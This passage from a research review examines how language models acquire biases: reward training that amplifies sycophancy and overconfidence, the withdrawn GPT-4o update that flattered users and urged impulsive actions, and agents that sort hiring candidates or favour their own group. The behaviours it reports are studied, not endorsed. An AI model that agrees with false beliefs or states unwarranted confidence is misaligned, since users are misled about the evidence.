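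To test where base-rate neglect comes from, researchers could find passages in a large body of text where people ignore base rates, and rewrite them so that the reasoning is correct. In a second version, they would reword the same passages but keep the mistakes, so that both versions contained equal amounts of rewritten material. They would train the same architecture on each version with several seeds, give all the models identical instruction tuning, and use fresh problems to estimate how heavily each model weights the prior and the evidence. If the models trained on the corrected text neglected base rates less, the mistaken passages would be a cause of the bias, and the size of the difference would show how much they contributed. If both sets of models had the same bias, those passages couldn't be the explanation, and researchers would have to look at the rest of the text, the architecture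 or the tuning.

Small models would make this affordable, but they have to be good enough to answer the questions, or they will score zero for the same reason as a model that calls every argument valid. Finding the passages may be harder than paying for the computing, because writers rarely say that they are ignoring a base rate. Much of the neglect would be in stories and news reports that never mention how common something is, and it isn't obvious how to correct those without also changing their subject.

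## Training by reward: overconfidence and agreement with the user

Training a language model on a new reward takes far less computation than pretraining it again, so researchers can start several copies from the same weights and train each on a different reward. Some experiments on overconfidence and on agreement with users therefore come close to the ideal test of causation.

### How a slight preference among raters grows

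Preference training usually takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score that fits these choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the raters' choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

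log odds of choosing A over B = score of A − score of B

Finally, without further input from the raters, the developers train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how training affects a small bias in the raters' choices. If the last training step works perfectly, it multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger β.

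Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that before this training the model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Raters comparing the two kinds of response choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The difference in scores is then log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.22:

| β | Probability of agreeing with the false belief |
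| --- | --- |
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

A model that reproduced the raters' choices would agree 55% of the time, but hard training raises the rate well above that. The same arithmetic applies if raters slightly prefer confident wording. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 10 would have raised that to just 7%.

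Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They also had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the chosen response more likely to agree with the user on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to on the rest. Preference training can therefore increase false agreement on some questions while reducing it on others, even when the reward model scores correction higher on most questions.

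### Overconfidence after preference training

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Pretraining encourages calibration through a penalty that preference training lacks. The penalty is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the text that came next, so it is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

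*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B and reports that the one with preference training was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with instruction tuning alone were better calibrated. Preference training may not be the only cause, though. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that attributed the problem mainly to instruction tuning and machine-written training data.

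An older set of experiments tested whether reward models cause overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked language models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards. The team then attached a confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another, and had reward models score both. The more confident copy consistently scored higher, even for answers that had been rejected in the original preference comparison.

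Since the two copies were otherwise identical, neither length nor accuracy can explain the difference. The source of the reward models' tendency is less clear. Leng and colleagues note that the usual training data rarely contain confidence ratings, so the models may have generalised from raters' preference for confident prose, or from something else.

To correct this tendency, the team trained the reward model further so that high confidence raised the score of a preferred answer and lowered the score of a rejected one. Models trained with the corrected reward model were better calibrated than models trained with the ordinary one, even when both were asked for confidence ratings in the same way during training. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. This is good evidence that the reward model caused some of the overconfidence, at least in the two small models the team trained, Llama3-8B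 and Mistral-7B.

### Making stated confidence cost something

Rewarding correct solutions instead of raters' choices removes the raters' tastes from the reward, but a correct answer still scores 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever confidence the model states. Admitting ignorance also scores 0, so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of most benchmarks.

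A scoring rule can put a price on wrong confidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% costs 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24 on average, and stating 99% costs 0.39. In general, for a true chance p and a stated confidence q,

expected cost = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

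which is lowest when q equals p.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted this penalty from the reward for correctness. If a model gives an answer with probability p of being correct and states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². An answer with a 60% chance of being correct therefore has an expected reward of 0.36. That is better than giving an answer the model knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which avoids the penalty but earns zero. A logarithmic penalty would also encourage honest confidence, but it would reduce the expected reward for the 60% answer to −0.07, so the model would do better by giving the deliberately wrong answer.

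The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
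| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's calibration errors are what one would expect from a model that always claimed 100% confidence. Such a model's error would be 1 minus its accuracy, which is 0.37 at an accuracy of 0.63 and 0.46 at 0.539. Its calibration on the trained task improved only because its accuracy rose closer to its stated confidence. On the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. The base model was also badly overconfident when asked for a number, so the penalty taught the model a skill it had lacked, rather than just restoring one that reward training had destroyed.

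The correctness-only model still had some information about its own uncertainty. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, its stated confidence identified the right one no better than chance. The average probability the model gave to the words of each answer identified the right one 72% of the time, and 60% of the time on other tasks. At least some of the overconfidence was therefore in what the model stated.

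Developers can instead adjust a model's confidence after training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that including calibration in the reward generally worked better than adjusting confidence afterward, and that doing both tended to work best. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same Brier penalty and also draws on the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. All these methods need a right answer to compare against, which many requests for advice don't have.

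### How much raters favour agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's views more than the evidence justifies. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 23 features to predict which of two responses human raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

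Agreement is the right response when the user is right, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both the user's claim and how far each response supported it. They applied this to three collections of human choices:

| Data | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
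| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Some of this preference was justified. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable response led by over 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral claims, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable response did slightly better on invalid moral claims.

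Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple story that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. That seems right about the raters, but preference training could still produce flattery, because a strong enough reward can considerably amplify a bias of this size. Because many claims are valid, a reward model may also learn that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with invalid claims.

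Replacing the human raters with a language model may not solve the problem. In another experiment, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The team had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. Values drawn at random sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

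### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and started withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

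The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But it did well in the company's standard tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged.

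Restoring the previous version removed the new behaviour, so something in the update caused it. The thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause, but the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a separate test of each change. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and nobody has publicly isolated the reward's effect.

### Agreement in newer models

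Preference training may more often adjust sycophancy than create it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. They wrote a verdict on a moral question into the model's first reply, then had the user either state the opposite opinion or make a neutral remark. Before instruction tuning and preference training began, models in most of the histories reversed the verdict more often after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. Later training widened this gap in some cases and narrowed it in others, and the median size of the change was 11 percentage points.

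In OLMo-3 7B, the excess rose from 24 to 59 points soon after the developers added data containing instructions midway through pretraining. Gupta and colleagues had found few flips in most base models. But they counted changed answers to multiple-choice questions, while Huang and Cai compared the probabilities of two verdict words.

The later training stages had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave in to the user on. For Tülu-3 8B, the answers of the version saved after preference training predicted most of the finished model's pattern, while those of a model trained differently from the same base predicted far less. Two models with the same average score can therefore fail on different questions, so one model's test results are a poor predictor of where the other will fail.

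The average also depends on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and compared each conversation with an identical one without the user's objection. On moral questions, a fairly confident contrary opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect, raising the rate by 21.7 points, compared with 13.1 for the contrary opinion. Across the ten models in the main comparison, a model's rank under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to its rank under the other.

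A changed answer is sometimes an improvement. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. A simple count of changed answers does not distinguish between these cases.

Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three generations of Google's Gemini. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 and Opus 5 at 1.77 on a separate scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic's scale covers excessive praise and apology as well as agreement, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model weighs a user's claims better.

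### Giving way in speech or changing the estimate

A model might agree with the user without changing its own estimate, or the user's remark might change the estimate. Some change is reasonable, because the user's belief is evidence. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one of two answers, and the user, who would be right 60% of the time on such questions, prefers the other. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the model's odds should fall from 9 to 1 to 6 to 1, leaving it 86% sure. To switch answers, it would have to give the user's opinion more than five times its proper weight, measured in log-odds.

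In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when users stated them as opinions without support. Describing the user as a beginner or an expert made almost no difference, although a more reliable person's opinion should count for more. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to separate deference to the user from a general response to opinions by measuring how far the model's estimate moves when the same belief is attributed to a third party.

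Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested more directly whether a user's suggestion changes only what a model says or also what it estimates to be true. They used two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question that the model could otherwise answer correctly. The model was told either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The wrong suggestion shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. A separate check confirmed that the models understood who would see their answers and could use that information when it mattered.

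This makes a deliberate show of agreement unlikely as the main explanation on such questions. It doesn't prove that the estimate changed, because a model could agree out of habit regardless of the audience. Evidence from inside models is mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a network's late layers overrode learned factual knowledge, which suggests that the correct answer was still available. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model during its reasoning revealed sycophancy better than the text alone did, so the sycophancy involved more than word choice.

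Other results from the audience study suggest that agreement with users is part of a wider tendency to accept claims in the prompt. Models followed a wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. In two smaller open models, the team set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero. This made the models less sycophantic and left their general abilities largely intact, but also made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

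That connection makes the bias harder to correct. In tests that included both true and false claims, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 agreed with users far less often, but it also rejected most claims from sources it had good reason to believe. Under Bayes' theorem, a model should respond more to strong evidence than to weak evidence, and reducing its response to both only replaces excessive agreement with a failure to use good evidence.

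### Whether a faulty reward excuses the model

Someone might object that these behaviours are correctly learned responses to a faulty reward, not errors of reasoning. If raters reward agreement, a model that agrees has learned its task well. If claiming 99% confidence carries no penalty, nothing in training corrects it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* supports part of this objection, since it traces sycophancy to the raters' preferences and finds no failure in how the reward model learns them. The model rewarded only for correctness also fits the objection, since it stated near-certainty even though its word probabilities held better information.

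The objection is useful for fixing the problem, because it suggests changing the reward, but it is less convincing as a defence of the finished system. A bank can be justified in blocking a payment that is probably legitimate, because missing a fraud can do more harm than stopping a legitimate payment. But a person who asks for an estimate wants one that reflects the evidence, and the raters' approval doesn't help them.

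Suppose a user is 60% sure of a claim and asks an assistant about it. If the assistant agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should make the user 86% sure. A sycophantic assistant might agree with 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125 and should make the user 63% sure. A user who mistakes the sycophantic assistant for the first one will be 86% sure after it agrees, whatever the model's internal estimate.

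## Experiments on biases that form while a model is at work

A language model can acquire a bias through in-context learning even when its weights are frozen. If it makes a series of decisions and sees the result of each, a few lucky or unlucky results near the start can influence its later decisions.

### Hiring from four invented groups

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a hiring game that psychologists had first given to people. The model plays a consultant to the mayor of an invented town whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one person from each village applies for a job, and the model picks one. It then learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if so.

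The twenty jobs fall into four types by the warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. Every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job, but the prompt doesn't mention this. The team ran the game 30 times for each model and style of prompt, with the jobs in a different order each time.

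Most of the models soon began hiring each village for its own type of job. To measure this, Wu and colleagues used entropy, which describes how evenly a group's hires are spread over the job types:

entropy = sum over job types of share × log₂(1 / share)

With four types, entropy is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly and 0 when they are all of one type. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups, so it runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete separation. A group with ten hires would contribute the following values:

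| Hires in each job type | Index |
| --- | --- |
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 0.24 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 1.28 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.53 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

Fair random hiring would still score 0.25, because small numbers of hires rarely divide evenly. People scored 0.84. The leading models in the study, which newer models have since overtaken, averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. The effect also appeared when the models could not earn points, both in assigning refugees to Canadian cities (1.13 on average) and in assigning conscripts to military camps (1.26).

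Newer and larger models scored higher than their predecessors. That doesn't necessarily make the older models fairer, because the index measures sorting and misses other kinds of favouritism. A model that hired a Tufa for every job would spread Tufas evenly over the job types and so score as perfectly fair. Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79, more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku's score must therefore have been below 0.23, slightly lower than random hiring would score. Haiku could have scored this low by rotating the groups or by ignoring the results. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models sort more because they infer more from past outcomes.

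### Luck during the game or a fixed association

If the sorting comes from early luck, a village should get different jobs in different runs, whereas if the model associates a name like "Weki" with a certain kind of work, the village should get the same jobs every time. Wu and colleagues compared each group's spread of jobs in every pair of runs, scoring each pair from 0 when the two spreads are identical to 1 when they have no job type in common. They call the average score the group assignment stochasticity index.

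| | Stratification | Variation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.84 | 0.47 |

Variation averaged 0.52 across the models, close to the figure for people, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned the patterns during each run. But the expected variation depends on how strongly a model sorts groups into job types. If a model confined each group to one job type chosen at random, a group would get the same type in a quarter of the pairs of runs, and the variation would be 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4 separated the groups almost completely, so its variation of 0.30 implies that a group had the same main job type in roughly 70% of pairs, compared with about half for o3.

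Claude's pattern therefore looks largely fixed. In another version of the game, the applicants were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the jobs were stereotypically linked to those groups. Variation in that version was between 0.14 and 0.30, and Wu and colleagues attributed the sorting mainly to associations the models already had. Judged against that range, Claude's direct answers about invented villages also depended heavily on something other than luck. When Claude reasoned before answering, its variation rose to 0.61, which fits learning during the run much better.

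The team also checked for fixed associations by asking for a single hire with no history, 20 times for each job, and pooling the 400 choices. The pooled scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, which the paper describes as well below the random baseline of 0.25. But that baseline applies to 40 hires. With 400, chance would produce a score of only about 0.02 if the model hired from the four groups equally often. Claude's score of 0.23 is about ten times that, though a few rarely hired groups could account for some of the excess.

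Tests of single hires might also miss an association that appears only over several rounds. In the published prompts, the villages and the lists of jobs both come in a fixed order, so a model might match them by position. Changing both orders from run to run would show whether it does. For now, the evidence that models form new patterns from chance results is good for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, weaker for o3, and poor for Claude Sonnet 4 when it answers directly.

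### A false belief or a cheap habit

Every hiring strategy in this game produces 36 successes out of 40 on average, so the model loses no points by sorting the villages. Sorting could seriously harm the applicants, since a whole village might be shut out of medicine, but this unfair treatment doesn't prove that the model weighed the evidence wrongly.

Strong sorting doesn't require a false belief, either. It can result from a rule that ignores everything about the groups except the last result: for each type of job, hire from the same village until someone fails, then try another. Each job type comes up ten times. The chance of no failure in the first nine hires is 0.9⁹, or 39%, and in that case one village gets all ten jobs. The chance of exactly one failure is also 39%. So in more than three-quarters of cases, one or two villages get all the jobs of a given type.

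The rule is also sensible, at least at first. After one good hire, someone who began with no idea of the success rates should put the chance of another success from the same village at two-thirds, compared with a half for a village they haven't tried, so returning is the better bet. A 90% success rate soon leaves little to gain from looking elsewhere.

When the success rate was only 10%, GPT-4o's hiring came close to random assignment. The rule explains this, since a model following it would change villages after nine hires out of ten. In a more realistic version, the team gave each job the success rate GPT-4o had estimated for the general population, from 6% to 87%. GPT-4o then scored 0.82 when answering directly and 0.60 when reasoning first. These results fit the habit well, but they don't exclude a stereotype, because a model with a good opinion of a group would probably also lose it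 if nearly all the group's members failed.

The people who played the original game did form beliefs, since they later rated some groups as more competent or caring than others. Wu and colleagues asked models about their beliefs in only one version of the game, in which each village had a 90% success rate at one type of job and 85%, 80% and 75% at the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to name the village most likely to succeed at particular jobs. They picked the best one 26.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. After 80 rounds, the figure was 26.2%.

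The paper treats this as a failure to explore, but with ten hires for each type of job, even someone who tried all four villages equally often and remembered every result would name the best one only about a third of the time. The question also required a single name, so a model with no opinion had to guess. Asking for each village's chance of success before and after the game would be more informative. If a model gave Wekis a 60% chance of succeeding as doctors after one failure, when doctors in general were succeeding nine times in ten, it would have a false belief. The experiments show that models sort people by group after little evidence, but not whether the models also misjudge the groups.

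### Remedies for sorting

Making the output more random by raising the temperature setting to 1.5 significantly reduced sorting in only one of four models, Qwen 2.5 72B, which still scored 0.91. Reasoning before answering lowered most of the leading models' scores, but often by no more than chance could explain. Instructions to be fair, or a statement that the town valued diversity, helped some models.

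Information about the individual applicants had a larger effect. In the refugee task, adding each person's age and education lowered the stratification index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Wu and colleagues conclude that relevant information works better. The results for the two pairs support this, but tattoo shape alone lowered the index about as much as age alone (0.44 against 0.43). Any visible difference between applicants may therefore give a model something besides the group to connect with the results.

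A payment for variety worked best. For each hire, the model received an extra

1 / (1 + number of previous hires from that group for that type of job)

When a village's first doctor earned a bonus of 1, its second 1/2 and its third 1/3, almost every model sorted less than random assignment would have, though Gemini still sorted strongly.

This bonus is large enough to hide a false belief even if it did not correct it. Suppose a model has already hired five Tufas for medical jobs and estimates that a Tufa has a 90% chance of success and a Weki 10%. Another Tufa would be worth 0.9 plus a bonus of 1/6, or about 1.07 points. The first Weki would be worth 0.1 plus a bonus of 1, or 1.10 points. A model with an extreme prejudice would therefore hire the Weki and score more by doing so.

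In a test where the groups really did differ, with each village best at one type of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires because it penalised correct choices along with mistaken ones. To use it, an employer would have to know already that the groups were equal, or accept fewer successful hires for the sake of fairness.

### Learning more from good results than bad ones

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave language models three learning tasks from psychology and found that the models changed their beliefs more after better-than-expected outcomes than after worse-than-expected ones. The asymmetry reversed when the models learned what an option they hadn't chosen would have produced, and it disappeared when the task no longer implied that they were making the choices.

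Lefebvre and colleagues simulated a learner with the same bias. It gave more weight to any outcome that supported its choice. In a hiring game, this bias could keep a model hiring from a village that first did well by luck. Suppose a model puts the chance that a hire succeeds at 90% for its favourite village and 75% for an untried one. If a hire from the favourite fails and the model lowers its estimate by a fifth, to 72%, it will switch to the untried village. If it lowers the estimate by only a tenth, to 81%, it will stay with its favourite.

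Schubert and colleagues found similar patterns in idealised agents that had learned how to learn by practising on many tasks for reward. Copying from human text is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, since training for reward on such tasks can also produce the asymmetry. The result also fits the finding that favouring one's own choices can help when choices are noisy.

The effect's disappearance when the model doesn't make the choice is harder to justify. A failed hire provides the same evidence about the applicant whoever made the decision, unless the decision itself carried information. A model that reacts less to the failure because the choice was its own departs from the Bayesian standard. An inexpensive safeguard to test would be having a second copy of the model review the record as though someone else had made the decisions.

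### Favouritism that disappears when it costs something

Researchers have also reported that language models favour members of their own group, even when the group is just an arbitrary label. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, argues that much of this effect came from tasks in which the model gave up nothing by favouring its group. In the usual version, a model splits ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another, and can keep none for itself. Chen compared this with a version in which the model could keep any of the points.

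The experiment used fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, including current ones. Eight agents running on the same model belonged to two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. They divided points among one another for ten rounds, and a program logged what each agent gave and received. Each agent then made separate test decisions, some with its log in the prompt and some without. Favouritism was the number of points an agent gave its own group minus the number it gave the other.

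When giving was free, the label alone produced 6.23 points of favouritism in GPT-4.1 mini, and the log added only 0.42. When the model could keep the points, the label's effect fell to 1.84 and the log's rose to 3.77. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the label's effect fell from 9.57 to 2.25, while the log's rose from 0.43 to 7.75. The log could add little when giving was free because Terra, with the label alone, already gave nearly all the points to its own group.

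One sentence in the free version stated that the model would receive nothing either way. Deleting only that sentence reduced the share of decisions that gave everything to one side from over half to a quarter. In the costly version, a plain-prose prompt eliminated the log's effect in GPT-4.1 mini. Chen makes the strong claim about history only for the nine models in which the effect persisted under every wording.

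The same objection applies to the hiring game, where a model gives up nothing by staying with its favourite village. A small bonus for hiring from a different village would show how strong the model's preference is. A model that switches for a hundredth of a point is sorting out of habit, while one that stays with its favourite when offered a tenth of a point is acting as though the other village's chance of success were at least ten percentage points lower. The bonus that Wu and colleagues offered was much too large to measure this.

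### Giving the same model different histories

Chen also wrote histories for the agents instead of letting them play. This comes close to the ideal test of cause, because the weights and the final decision stay the same while the experimenter changes only the record. In one history each group favoured itself, in another everyone split the points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other side. The figures below are points of favouritism towards the agent's own group, with the labels hidden:

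| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

The history clearly causes the favouritism, and all fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group when their own group had favoured it. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed loyalty to their own group. The result for Opus 5.5 suggests that some models also tend to avoid favouring their own group, which limits how far they conform.

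Conforming isn't necessarily a mistake, since there is no correct way for an agent to divide ten points. Better evidence of bias comes from a history in which the groups favoured themselves, but one member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it every time and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider. The four smallest gave more to the stingy member of their own group, and GPT-4.1 mini did so by 4.31 points. In these small models, the group's record outweighed much more relevant evidence about the individuals.

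Showing the labels changed the result for some of the other models. GPT-4.1 favoured the generous outsider by 1.62 points when labels were hidden, but favoured the stingy member of its own group by about 0.5 points when they were visible. The log already contained everyone's group, so the labels added no new evidence. They seem to have made the model give more weight to group membership.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how a group's first moves can determine its later behaviour. When copies of Astra played one another, they split the points evenly in 590 of 592 logged replies, so they had an even-handed record to conform to. When the prompt contained a partisan history instead, Astra was as partisan as many of the other models. Testing only the live group would have suggested that Astra had no tendency towards favouritism.

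### Groups of agents that form impressions of one another

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2026) looked for stereotypes in a simulated workplace where agents had numbers for names and ran on identical models. In each episode, a program gave every agent a random task with an 80% chance of success, regardless of which agent did it. The agents saw the results and talked to one another. At the end, each agent described which jobs suited its colleagues, and another language model turned the descriptions into data.

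Within a single run, the agents linked some colleagues to particular jobs with scores between 0.8 and 1. Across all runs, the links between colleagues' numbers and jobs were nearly uniform, so a number like "3" had no fixed association with any job. When Guo and Xu gave the agents names, ages and descriptions of their appearance, consistent stereotypes appeared. For example, Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, scored 0.52 for data scientist.

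The patterns grew stronger when another agent acted as boss and assigned the tasks. The index of role stereotyping averaged about 0.9 with a boss and about 0.7 when the program assigned tasks at random. The index is the highest-scoring job category's share of the total score, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. With the study's four categories, 0.9 means the top category had about 65% of the total score, and 0.7 means it had about 50%.

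These figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. If an agent happened to get three data science tasks and succeeded at all of them, a colleague who has to say which job suits it can reasonably choose data science. Finding an error would require comparing the evaluations with what each agent's record justified, allowing for how few tasks it had done. A boss that repeats assignments also gives agents more specialised records, so some of the increase may reflect accurate judgements of those records.

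Groups can also develop biases that are hard to see in their members. Chen cites earlier work in which populations of agents playing naming games, where players try to settle on the same name for something, developed shared conventions and collective biases. A small asymmetry in how agents respond to disagreement is enough to cause this. Suppose each agent initially chooses A or B with equal probability. When two agents disagree, one of them, picked at random, may switch. If it holds B, it switches to A 60% of the time, and if it holds A, it switches to B 40% of the time. Starting from an even split, two agents settle on A 60% of the time, ten agents 88%, and 24 agents more than 99%.

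A test of the agents' first choices would find no preference for either name, yet the large group nearly always reaches the same result. An experimenter could predict that result only by testing how agents respond after a disagreement, or by running the whole group several times.

### Clearing the context and storing a memory

Clearing the context removes a bias that formed within it, so the model had to form its pattern again in each new run of the hiring game. Saved notes can bring such a bias back, and the log in Chen's experiment works like a simple memory of this kind. Each test decision was a separate call to the model, connected to the earlier rounds only by the log in the prompt. Two rounds of history in the log were enough to raise favouritism by 7.4 points in GPT-5.6 Terra. When Chen left the log out, the favouritism that came from the agents' history disappeared and only the label's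 own effect remained.

Removing group labels from a stored record may not remove the bias. In Chen's tests, favouritism often survived when the labels were hidden, because the log still identified each individual and showed how that individual's group had behaved. When the candidates were given new names that weren't in the log, favouritism with hidden labels fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 points to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. But changing the names didn't help when the labels were visible, because the history also affected how agents treated strangers from the two groups.

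A stored record can sustain an attitude for a long time. In one set of tests, members of the agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along with it. The agent then rated how strongly it identified with each group. GPT-4.1 rated its own group 2.5 points below the other group, and still 2.1 points below after fifteen uneventful rounds. This persistence isn't an error in itself, because uneventful rounds provide little reason to forgive. The agent could still respond to relevant new evidence, since its rating of its own group recovered to 0.3 points above the other group's when the rest of its group publicly reprimanded the offenders.

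The hiring experiments didn't include a comparable test of whether contrary evidence would undo the sorting. Researchers could let a model settle into a pattern, then reduce the favoured village's success rate and count the failures before the model hires from other villages. They could also show it successes by people from the neglected villages, so that its own choices no longer limited what it learned. A model that kept avoiding those villages after many such successes would have a persistent bias, whereas one that quickly resumed hiring from them would only have lacked evidence.

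How a memory describes the past may matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a hiring assistant works in a town where 90% of hires succeed, and the first Aima doctor it hires fails. If its memory records "Aima doctors: 0 successes out of 1", a later session can combine this record with the general success rate. If that rate is given the weight of ten earlier hires, the estimate for Aima doctors falls only from 90% to 82%, and ten subsequent successes would bring it back to just over 90%.

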